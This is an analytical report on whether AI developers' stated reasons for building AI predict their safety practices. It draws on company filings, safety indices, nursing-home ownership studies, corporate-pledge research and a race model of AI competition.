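# Does an organization's stated reason for building AI predict its safety practices?

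## What counts as a stated motive and as a safety practice

Organizations give different reasons for building advanced AI. Some describe it as a scientific project, others as a business, and government programs as a matter of defense. A few companies say that advanced AI is dangerous and that careful people should be among those who build it. If that last reason has much effect in practice, the companies that give it should test their models more rigorously, release them more gradually, secure them better and publish more than other organizations do.

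People outside AI organizations want to know whether stated motives predict safety practices because they have little else to judge them by. A regulator with few inspectors has to decide where to send them, and an engineer with two job offers, a foundation with a grant to make, or a hospital choosing a supplier faces a similar choice. Future shareholders have faced it too since October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell stock to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company had told people other than investors very little about the risks they face.

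In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is based on grades that seven experts gave to nine companies, the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how those companies behaved in business and in lobbying. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". A stated motive is an organization's reason for existing rather than a promise about its conduct, so it could still help predict safety practices even if stated commitments do not.

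### Four motives and twelve organizations

In this report, a stated motive is the reason for building AI that an organization gives in its charter, its filings, its mission page or its leaders' public statements. A scientific motive is to understand intelligence or the world, or to advance knowledge. A commercial motive is to build products or serve customers, and a national-security motive is to serve a state's defense, intelligence or strategic position. An organization has a safety motive if it says it exists at least partly to make advanced AI safe. A promise to be careful is not enough.

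Anthropic is the easier of the two large safety cases to code, but harder than its reputation suggests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, gives the company's legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's lasting good. The word "safe" appears neither in that clause nor in the 2021 version that Willison (2026) quoted from the company's incorporation papers, which referred to humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. The 2026 filing mentions safety one sentence earlier, where Anthropic explains its legal structure by its commitment to AI "safety and responsibility". The coding therefore depends on reading the whole passage, and a coder who searched only the purpose clause for "safe" would get a different result.

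OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is harder to classify. In its charter, OpenAI says it will "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI also commits to the research needed to make AGI safe. These commitments meet the definition. But in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the yearly form that US nonprofits file, the mission is only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". By then, OpenAI had reworded its mission six times in nine such forms, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) repeated the short version in its June public policy agenda, which lists safety among its policy priorities. In *Our principles*, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) plainly makes wide distribution the goal. He wants "truly general AI in the hands of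 as many people as possible", and addresses new risks under the fourth of five principles, "resilience".

In the same tax form, however, OpenAI describes its year's work as steps toward "safe, effective, and productive" general-purpose AI. Altman writes that the company needs to make safe systems, and expects periods when it must work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further. In these texts safety is still a condition on the work, but it is much less clear whether it is still a reason for the work. OpenAI stays in the safety group because of its charter, but a coder who read only the 2026 documents could defend moving it to the commercial group.

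| Organization | Stated purpose | Coding | Doubt about the coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" | Safety | Low |
| OpenAI | "safe and beneficial AGI" in the charter; no mention of safety in the 2024 tax form's mission line | Safety | High |
| Safe Superintelligence | To build a superintelligence that is safe, and to sell nothing before it | Safety | Low |
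| Google DeepMind | To build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit; in its early years, to solve intelligence | Scientific | High |
| xAI | To understand the universe | Scientific | Medium |
| DeepSeek | To work out the nature of general AI, from curiosity | Scientific | Medium |
| Meta | To give everyone a personal superintelligence | Commercial | Low |
| Alibaba | To make doing business easy anywhere | Commercial | Low |
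| Mistral | To make the most advanced AI available to everyone, businesses above all | Commercial | Medium |
| Z.ai | To teach machines to think as people do | Commercial | High |
| Allen Institute for AI (nonprofit laboratory) | To do AI research that helps with the world's large problems | Scientific | Low |
| DARPA (US defense research agency) | To invest in breakthrough technology for national security | National security | Low |

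The first two rows quote governing documents and filings. The other ten paraphrase slogans, launch announcements and leaders' letters. These aren't binding, and organizations can reword them at any time, so the coding of those ten rows is provisional.

Google DeepMind is hard to classify. Its promise to build AI "responsibly" is very close to Anthropic's legal purpose, and if that word alone established a safety motive, both companies would have one. Anthropic presents safety as the reason for its unusual structure, while Google DeepMind grew out of a research program and belongs to an advertising and cloud business. That difference is real, but it is a weak basis for putting them in separate categories. This report classes Z.ai, a Chinese developer that came out of Tsinghua University, as commercial despite its scientific-sounding slogan, because it presents itself to investors and customers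 as a seller of models. xAI may be more commercial than its stated aim of understanding the universe suggests. PitchBook (2026) describes it as a division of the rocket company SpaceX that supplies Anthropic under contract while competing with it.

None of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades has a stated national-security motive, although most of them now want military customers. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, and xAI and Mistral also seek defense partnerships. The coding ignores military contracts because they do not change a company's stated reason for existing. Safe Superintelligence is missing from most comparisons because the institute does not grade it.

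### Stated motive, real motive and legal form

A stated motive does not show what anyone actually wants. A founder may believe what a charter says, or may have found that its wording attracts good researchers. Outsiders cannot tell which, but they do not need to know in order to use the statement to predict behavior. A statement that is partly advertising can still be a useful signal if organizations that make it behave differently from those that do not. Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for a gap between what an organization formally declares and what it does, which can occur even when the declaration was sincere.

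Statements also vary with their audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's share filing closely and concluded that Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. In his reading, Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, a company can understate a safety motive in a filing for investors as easily as it can overstate one on a recruitment page.

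Tax forms have a different weakness. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by WTOP, cautioned that they are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission. For example, OpenAI reported one employee and about $7.8 million in expenses on its 2024 form, because the form covers only the nonprofit parent and the companies under it build the models.

Legal form is distinct from both stated motive and safety practice. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters also name a public purpose that directors must weigh. Anthropic says its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose. This leaves directors free to favor profit in a given decision. Anthropic also has a trust whose members have no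 financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's founders, through a company they own, will hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and Mowshowitz interprets the arrangement as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the operating company's shares but appoints all of its directors and can replace them at any time. Fortune conflated ownership with control when it wrote that the foundation had given up 74% of its control in the 2025 restructuring. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the foundation's wealth, which consists largely of shares and warrants in the company it is supposed to govern. OpenAI regards this as aligning incentives, but one could also see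 it as giving the charity a commercial motive.

The two large safety-motivated developers share this legal form. If their safety practices are better than other companies', the cause might be the legal form, the motive, or whatever led their founders to choose both.

### Four practices and what outsiders can check

Evaluation depth is the range, effort and independence of the tests that a developer runs for dangerous abilities and behavior before it uses or releases a model. Developers publish a system card (or model card) with a model to report its abilities, tests and safeguards. A reader can use the card to check which abilities the developer tested for, such as cyberattack or self-replication, and how hard the testers tried to draw them out. Some developers also run controlled trials of whether a model helps people do harm. Independence is harder to judge because an outside tester may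 depend on the developer for income. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each evaluator.

Release staging means giving access in steps, for example to selected users first, instead of to everyone at once. It is the easiest of the four to observe because dates and access lists are mostly public, although the institute has no separate indicator for it among its 37. The last possible stage is to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, which makes it an open-weight model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. Developers do not always control the stages. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release, on national-security grounds, so that interruption in access is not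 evidence about Anthropic's motive.

Model security is the protection of weights and systems against theft, leaks and insiders. Outsiders can see little of this beyond which measures a company names, whether it pays people who report flaws, and which breaches become public. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights, and looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. Those assessments are sensible to grade, but they don't measure model security, because a company can test thoroughly whether its model can break into other people's computers and still protect its own systems poorly.

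Disclosure covers what an organization publishes about its models, tests, incidents and internal rules. The main documents are system cards, incident reports and safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores disclosure out of 100, with one point for each item on which a company gives enough information. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures willingness to fill in the paperwork.

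Disclosure also affects scores on the other three measures, since outsiders learn about tests and security mostly from what developers choose to publish. A company that tests thoroughly but doesn't publish the results looks much like one that doesn't test. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this and says it has to assume official reports are truthful. Good results on all four practices are therefore weaker evidence about a developer than four independent results would be.

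A measure of safety practice can also partly measure stated motive. One of the institute's governance indicators is whether a company's structure and mandate put safety above profit. Another indicator is whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A company that says it exists for the sake of safety will tend to score well on both, so overall grades will correlate with stated motive partly because they include these indicators. The institute's risk-assessment grade is a better measure of practice because it covers tests that companies have carried out rather than their promises.

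### What "predict" would require

The weakest sense of "predict" is correlation, meaning that developers with a safety motive have better safety practices, on average, than developers without one. Nine companies can provide only limited evidence of this, and its strength depends on how they are classified. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two safety companies and took the top two places in a ranking, the probability of this happening by chance would be one in 36, because nine companies form 36 possible pairs. If OpenAI were classified as commercial instead, the finding would be that the only safety company came first, which would happen by chance one time in nine. If Google DeepMind were also classified as a safety company, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the three took the top three places, the probability would be one in 84.

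One debatable classification can therefore determine whether the same ranking looks like chance or like evidence that motive predicts safety practices. That is a reason to settle the classifications before looking at the grades, and to distrust any result that depends on how OpenAI or Google DeepMind is classified. Even then the process is not blind, because anyone who classifies these companies in 2026 already has an impression of which ones are careful.

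In a more useful sense, motive predicts safety practices if the correlation holds among organizations of similar size and technical level that face similar laws. Size matters because testing costs money. Technical level matters because a developer with a more capable model has more dangerous abilities to test for and more reason to hold the model back. Law matters because it can push companies with quite different motives into the same behavior. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Those five companies span three of the four motives.

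Membership in an industry group, rather than stated motive, could also explain a company's safety practices. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in July 2023, is an association of large AI developers that works on safety practices. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI belong to it, but so do Google and Meta, and all four may have picked up the same habits there. Wan and colleagues also find that transparency varies with a company's business model: the three most transparent of the 13 companies they scored all sell mainly to other businesses.

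Nine companies are too few for any statistical method to separate at least four rival explanations at once. We can instead compare pairs that differ in motive but are similar in most other respects, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and check whether the same difference appears in several kinds of evidence. A motive predicts a practice only if the organization stated the motive before adopting the practice, since a company with a good testing team may well start to describe itself as a safety company afterwards. The best evidence would come from organizations that changed their stated reason while their size, their models and the laws that apply to them stayed roughly the same.

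## What economic theory and other industries lead one to expect

Nine AI companies are too few to support much of a conclusion on their own, but other industries have hundreds or thousands of organizations to compare. Researchers have studied whether nonprofit nursing homes give better care than for-profit ones, and whether corporations that declare a social purpose break fewer laws. Neither case closely matches AI, but they give some idea of how large an effect to expect and which practices are most likely to show it.

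### Giving up the profit from cutting corners

Some products are hard to judge even after you have bought them. A family paying for a nursing home cannot easily find out whether the staff sedate residents to keep them quiet, and no contract could rule out every such shortcut. A hospital that licenses an AI model is in a similar position because it cannot tell how hard the developer looked for dangerous behavior before release.

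Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, modeled how a founder might win buyers' trust in such a market. The founder first chooses a legal form, then sells the product at an agreed price, and only afterwards decides on its quality, q. Quality costs c(q) to produce, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The founder also suffers a noncash loss of b for every unit of quality withheld, which could be damage to the founder's reputation or simply a dislike of serving people badly.

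The founder of a for-profit firm keeps whatever cash is left over, but the founder of a nonprofit can only spend it on perquisites such as better offices or shorter working days. A dollar of perquisites is worth only d dollars to the founder, where d is less than 1.

The founder chooses quality after the buyer has paid. A for-profit founder therefore improves the product until the next improvement would cost more than b, which is the point where c′(q) = b. A dollar saved is worth only d to a nonprofit founder, and because d is below 1, the nonprofit founder continues to a higher quality, where c′(q) = b/d. For example, if costs are q²/2, b is 0.4 and d is 0.5, the for-profit firm supplies quality of 0.4 and the nonprofit 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the best possible.

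Buyers who foresee this will pay the nonprofit more, so even a completely selfish founder may prefer to run one. The choice depends on how much money is at stake. If buyers would pay 1 for a perfect product, and 1 less for each unit of missing quality, the founder in this example gets 0.16 from the nonprofit and 0.08 from the for-profit firm. If buyers would pay 2 for a perfect product, the founder gets 0.66 from the nonprofit and 1.08 from the for-profit firm. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. That fits the history of OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit and now builds its models in a for-profit company.

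Nonprofit status is also credible only to the extent that rules deter firms from abandoning it. If a founder can collect the money and then convert the firm to a for-profit, buyers have no reason to trust its nonprofit status. Glaeser and Shleifer think US law makes such conversions unattractive enough for the commitment to be fairly credible, although they note that many nonprofit hospitals became for-profit when insurers reduced their revenue.

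A founder may not need nonprofit status. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended the model to repeated sales and found that founders prefer for-profit status where they can sustain a reputation. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) cites Compartamos and BancoSol, for-profit lenders that did much to widen access to capital in developing countries. The lack of a nonprofit charter is therefore weak evidence that a company doesn't care about quality.

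AI differs from these examples in who gets hurt. In the economic model, the buyer suffers from poor quality and pays extra to avoid it. If someone uses an AI model to attack a power grid, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer, so they cannot reward a careful developer by paying a higher price. Selfish founders then have little reason to give up the right to distribute profit, and we should expect this mainly from founders who care about the harm for its own sake. Still, a developer that has given up that right gains less than others from skimping on safety.

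### What nursing homes show

Nursing homes are a good test of the model because for-profit and nonprofit homes sell the same service side by side. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favored nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in only three. The other 39 had less consistent results.

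| Measure | Nonprofit homes compared with for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number or training of staff | 11% higher | 7% to 14% higher |
| Odds of pressure ulcers | 9% lower | 2% to 17% lower |
| Odds of physical restraint | 7% lower | 18% lower to 5% higher |
| Deficiencies found by government inspectors | 10% fewer | 22% fewer to 4% more |

All four differences favor nonprofit homes, but only those in staffing and pressure ulcers are statistically significant. The clearest result is for staffing, which a home buys directly. The results for residents are weaker. The share with pressure ulcers was about 0.6 percentage points lower in nonprofit homes, from a base of roughly 7%. By the standard sample-size formula, a single study would need about 28,000 residents in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

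No one will ever have data like that on AI developers. If ownership matters about as much for AI safety as it does in nursing homes, a comparison of nine companies will probably miss the effect, and ownership alone is unlikely to explain a large difference in how two AI companies test their models.

Glaeser and Shleifer's model gives another reason to expect small measured gaps. It concerns quality that buyers cannot verify in court, which researchers will usually have trouble measuring too. Inspectors can count ulcers and staff hours, so a for-profit home has some reason to keep those figures respectable while saving money elsewhere.

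Whether ownership causes the difference is less certain. Researchers have never assigned nursing homes to owners at random, most of the studies come from the United States, and their results vary widely for reasons that Comondore and colleagues could not identify. Later work has not reversed the finding. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, which applies standard guidelines for judging whether a correlation is causal, identifies three systematic reviews that found poorer care in for-profit homes. *Psychosocial Work Environment and Well-Being of Direct-Care Staff* cites a review with similar results for Europe, North America and Oceania.

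*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) is a larger single comparison. It used the compulsory quality audits of all 10,168 nursing homes in Germany, 41% of which were for-profit. The for-profit homes did worse in five of six quality categories and charged about 10% less. The model predicts both differences, but the lower price means that some families may have received the quality they paid for.

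### Why ownership is a poor stand-in for motive

Studies of nursing homes record who legally owns a home but not why the owner says it exists. Glaeser and Shleifer's model separates the two, with b covering the reputation at stake and how much the founder cares about quality, and d reflecting the legal form. In the example above, a for-profit founder with a b of 0.8 instead of 0.4 would supply the same quality as the nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have convinced everyone of her commitment to the poor even while running a for-profit firm.

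The effects of legal form and motive are also hard to separate in data. Under fairly mild assumptions, founders with a higher b are the ones who choose nonprofit status, and Glaeser and Shleifer suggested in the 1998 working paper that this choice can signal a taste for quality. The 11% staffing gap may therefore reflect both the legal form and the people who choose it. If both effects are positive, motive alone accounts for less than 11%.

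Among AI developers, the nursing home evidence applies best to the Allen Institute for AI, which is a nonprofit. It applies poorly to Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, which can pay out its profits, so its d in the model is 1, as for any other company. OpenAI is a mixed case because its foundation cannot distribute profit but its other shareholders can make money. If a safety motive improves practice at Anthropic or OpenAI, it has to do so mainly through b, meaning what their leaders and staff care about and the reputation they would lose.

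### Statements that cost nothing

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and no one can enforce it, since honest and dishonest speakers can then say the same thing. A founder loses nothing by writing "safe" on a website, but does lose something by giving up the right to profit.

Sociologists reached a similar view through different reasoning. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that the need to look legitimate leads organizations to adopt formal policies that they then ignore in their daily work, a gap called decoupling. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a less obvious kind, in which an organization faithfully carries out a policy that does little for its supposed purpose. An AI developer could promise tests and not run them, or run every test it promised and still fail to detect the danger.

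Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, tested whether the values companies advertise correlate with profitability, stock market valuation, customer satisfaction or class action lawsuits. In 2011 they collected the values listed on the websites of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index and sorted them into nine groups. About 85% of the companies had a section on their values. Some 80% advertised innovation and 70% integrity. The only correlation they found was that companies advertising integrity had more satisfied customers.

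This is only an indirect test of honesty, because a company can live up to its values without making more money. Lawsuits are a more direct test, and that result was also null. One possible reason is that a value most companies claim can't distinguish between them. In AI, the word "responsible" has this problem. Fewer companies say they exist to make AI safe, so that claim could still be informative.

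A more direct test became possible in August 2019, when 181 chief executives signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, an association of large US companies. They declared their commitment to employees, communities and the environment as well as to shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 of the signatory companies with 3,961 other listed companies. The signatories were unusually large, so the study weighted the other companies to match them as a group on size, profitability, growth and several other characteristics. It counted federal penalties of more than $5,000 in 2018, before the statement, and in 2020, after it.

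Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than the weighted comparison group to have a violation in a given year. The gap was 14.3 points for labor violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. Their carbon emissions were no better than those of comparable companies and sometimes worse. None of this improved after they signed, though the data cover only two years, which is little time for a large company to change. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also looked at 59 companies that joined later, when signing was less risky, and found them no different from companies that never signed.

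There are good reasons to doubt that the signatories meant to change anything. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who found that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval. Bebchuk and Tallarita later checked whether the bylaws, governance guidelines and director pay policies of 136 signatories matched the statement. According to Fortune (2021), the Business Roundtable objected strongly to their methods. But *BRT Statement of Corporate Purpose* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) quotes the association's own clarification that it was not promoting "radical changes to corporate governance structures". On that reading, the statement described what the companies thought they were already doing, and the violation records are the relevant evidence against that belief.

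The main published disagreement comes from Dammann and Lawrence (2024). In *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, they argue that a chief executive who signs and then behaves badly risks public shaming, and that one who signs insincerely is more likely to be caught. Insincere executives should therefore sign less often, which would make a signature an informative but "fuzzy" signal.

Dammann and Lawrence found that signatories had higher ratings than other companies for environmental and social conduct in six of seven categories in 2019, and kept most of that lead in 2021. Only their workforce and community ratings improved faster than other companies', and the researchers warn that the workforce result is fragile. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were also 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to end their business in Russia. This comparison covers more than 4,000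 US companies and controls for size, debt and industry, but not for whether a company had any business in Russia. The difference may therefore partly reflect that signatories tend to be large multinationals.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had better ratings. They point to earlier research in which such ratings were correlated with how much a company disclosed, but not with its violations or emissions. So the same companies could publish more, earn higher ratings and break the law more often.

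The same could happen with AI developers, whose grades also depend heavily on disclosure. Better grades for a safety-motivated company would be more convincing if it also did better on measures that don't depend on its own reports, such as breaches or findings by outsiders with internal access.

Dammann and Lawrence's argument also depends on somebody noticing bad behavior. In a Columbia Business School summary, Rajgopal describes customers as the best remaining check on corporate pledges until someone can enforce them, but only to the extent that customers can see what companies do. If a stated motive works as a signal, it should therefore predict release staging, which is mostly public, better than it predicts model security, which is mostly hidden.

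### Staff who take the mission seriously

A statement that is free to make may still have effects if it changes who applies for a job. In Guiso and colleagues' account, a company that advertises a value is more likely to attract and keep people who share it. Those people can then enforce it in ways a court cannot, because they can shun a colleague for behavior they have seen but could never prove. This only works if the company's leaders also act on the value.

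Goldman Sachs is one of their examples. The bank put integrity at the front of its share prospectus and used it in recruiting. Years later Greg Smith, a vice president, resigned and complained in the New York Times that the culture had gone. The bank disputed this, but the case shows how an employee who believed a company's stated values can publicly embarrass it when it seems to have abandoned them.

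The data support only part of this account. *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), an early draft of the study, found no correlation between the values companies advertised and the values their employees, or even their managers, held. If companies' websites were attracting like-minded people, the two should have been correlated. But Guiso and colleagues also had survey answers from about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies, including whether management's actions matched its words. Among the publicly traded companies, perceived integrity one standard deviation higher was associated with a stock market valuation 0.19 standard deviations higher. As they say, this doesn't prove that integrity was the cause.

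They also found that perceived integrity was 0.21 standard deviations lower at publicly traded companies than at similar private ones, but companies backed by venture capital showed no such drop. Venture-backed companies are probably the better comparison for a young AI developer like Anthropic, even though it is about to sell shares to the public.

For AI, the obvious next step would be to survey staff anonymously on whether leaders keep their safety promises. That would probably be more informative than rereading the charters.

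### When competition overrides motive

AI developers watch one another closely, and a company that wants to test a model for another three months has to consider who will release one in the meantime. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

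The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. The most capable team will usually win if µ is large, whatever precautions it takes, but when µ is small, the teams are so closely matched that the one taking the fewest precautions is likely to win.

The model represents motive with a parameter e, called "enmity". A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

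When two teams don't know how capable either of them is, a team that lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases lowering safety makes a disaster slightly more likely. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/2, so each team chooses s = µ/(2e), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With n teams, the rule is s = µ/(en).

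If µ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving enmity reduces that chance to zero. If µ is only 0.5, the chance is 75% when enmity is 1 and 50% when enmity is 0.5. Adding teams increases the risk, and five teams with µ and e at 1 face an 80% chance of disaster. Knowing more about one another also increases it. When two teams with µ and e at 1 know both their capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks.

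The four stated motives only partly predict enmity. A commercial developer loses its market if a rival wins, so its enmity should be high. A national-security program's enmity could even exceed 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. A scientist's enmity should be lower, since someone else's discovery still answers the question. A safety motive implies low enmity only if the organization would be content for another careful developer to succeed first. If its leaders believe that nobody else can be trusted with the technology, its enmity is high even if its stated motive is safety.

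Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their results don't cover a safety-motivated team facing one that is determined to win. The following results come from solving their model for a "safety-minded" team with an enmity of 0 and a "hostile" team with an enmity of 1, again with no information about capabilities.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Safety level of each team if both are hostile | Safety-minded team facing a hostile one | Hostile team facing a safety-minded one | Chance of disaster: both hostile | Chance of disaster: one of each |
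|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 50% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 75% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 95% | 88% |

In every row, the safety-minded team is more careful than the other, so motive predicts the ranking, but in a tight race it predicts little else. When µ is 0.1, the safety-minded team takes almost no precautions, even though it doesn't want to win for its own sake. If it were fully careful, it would certainly lose, and everyone would have to live with the hostile team's AI. Safety-motivated companies give much the same argument for staying at the frontier, and it may help explain why AI companies have withdrawn pledges to pause.

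The hostile team also becomes more careful when its rival is safety-minded, because it has less need to cut corners against an opponent that cuts few. This makes the effect of motive harder to detect, since a careful company that improved its rivals' behavior would stand out less. Motive could therefore have a large effect on the industry as a whole even if the gap between companies is small.

The race model includes no data, and some of its assumptions fit AI development poorly. It describes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new models every few months and can lose customers over a bad one. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that teams may need a certain amount of safety to build something that works in the real world. Where that is true, precautions do not slow a team down. The model is most relevant to precautions that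 take time, such as long tests before release or holding back a finished model, and less relevant to publishing a safety framework.

### What each theory predicts for AI developers

The theories agree that a stated motive should have a modest effect at most. They disagree about where it should show up.

| Theory | Prediction for AI developers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up profit | Developers that cannot distribute profit test more than similar for-profit ones; benefit corporations have no advantage from their legal form alone | Nonprofit developers with similar models and budgets test no more than companies do |
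| Cheap talk and decoupling | Safety-motivated developers publish more and get better grades for their documents, but do no better on security, incidents or inside reviews | A lead that persists on measures that do not rely on the developer's own reports |
| Costly signals | Safety-motivated developers do better on practices that outsiders can see, such as release staging | No lead even where a broken promise would be obvious |
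| Staff selection | Safety practices last while employees believe in the mission and can object; breaches lead to resignations and public complaints | Leaders drop important practices and staff don't react |
| Racing | Motives affect the order of developers, but all of them cut slow and costly precautions when rivals are close | A developer keeps such a precaution after a less careful rival has caught up |

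Several of these explanations could be true at once. A safety-motivated company might publish more about safety than its rivals, test somewhat more, and still shorten its tests when a competitor catches up. Ranking companies at one point in time cannot show which explanations are right, because nearly all of them are consistent with safety-motivated companies ranking first. It is more informative to compare what a company publishes with what outsiders find when given access, and to compare its behavior before and after a rival catches up.

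## A survey of 72 projects that coded goals and safety engagement

Two surveys of AI projects test the link between motive and safety more directly than studies of nursing homes can, and they cover far more than nine organizations. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45 projects that were trying to build AGI and recorded each one's stated purpose and whether it was doing anything about safety. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) covered 72 projects after a wider search. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which researches threats to humanity as a whole, published both.

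Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, so its results describe the field in 2020, before Anthropic existed, when 30 of the 72 projects had roughly five full-time staff or fewer. They are still worth examining because the survey's appendix gives the evidence behind every coding, which lets readers recount the projects and see how much the results depend on the coders' choices.

### How the survey worked

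Fitzgerald and colleagues started from the 2017 list, then searched Google, the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub, and the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings. They counted a project as active if it had published anything between 2018 and 2020, even a website update. There were too many groups working only on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, to examine each one, so the survey includes these groups only if they said they were trying to build AGI.

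The coding scheme had six possible goals, and a project could have several:

- humanitarianism, meaning benefit to humanity as a whole
- intellectualism, which covers both the achievement of building AGI and its use to gain knowledge
- profit for the builders
- animal welfare
- ecocentrism, or benefit to natural ecosystems
- transhumanism, or benefit to advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself

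Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only explicit statements by a project or its team as evidence of a goal, and ignored context such as whether a project belonged to a company. Graphen, a US company that advertised "enterprise-ready" products, said on its website that it wanted to use AI to make an impact in real life, so they coded it as having a humanitarian goal and no profit goal. The rule has an advantage, because if the coders had inferred a profit motive from corporate ownership, their data on goals would largely have repeated their data on institutions.

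The coders sorted projects into four categories of safety engagement. "Active" projects had dedicated efforts to address AGI safety, "moderate" ones acknowledged the issue without such efforts, and "dismissive" ones argued that the concerns were mistaken. Projects were "unspecified" if the coders found too little information to judge. A project that both worked on safety and dismissed other people's worries counted as active, such as Susaro, whose founder promised unprecedented safety but called a class of AGI doomsday scenarios logically incoherent.

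### Goals, institutions and safety in 2020

Humanitarian goals were the most common, stated by 38 projects, followed by intellectual goals, stated by 26. Only three projects stated a profit goal, although 45 were at for-profit corporations. The coders found no goal for 18 projects. Of the other 54, 70% claimed to be helping humanity, which is probably too common a claim to distinguish careful projects from careless ones.

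Of the 72 projects, 18 were active on safety, 12 were moderate, four were dismissive, and the other 38 had no identifiable position. Fitzgerald and colleagues call both active and moderate projects "engaged". The table gives their counts of engaged projects and a separate count of active ones taken from the appendix.

| Group | Projects | Active or moderate | Active only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely humanitarian goals | 20 | 11 (55%) | 7 (35%) |
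| Purely intellectual goals | 11 | 4 (36%) | 3 (27%) |
| No goal identified | 18 | 7 (39%) | 2 (11%) |
| Corporate only | 42 | 19 (45%) | 9 (21%) |
| Academic only | 13 | 5 (38%) | 4 (31%) |
| Nonprofit only | 4 | 3 (75%) | 3 (75%) |

Fitzgerald and colleagues saw three main clusters in their data: companies that stated humanitarian goals and engaged with safety, academic projects that stated intellectual goals and did not engage, and small private companies that had a range of goals and did not engage either. In 2017, Baum had already reported the contrast between companies and academic projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that academic projects in particular had done relatively little about safety.

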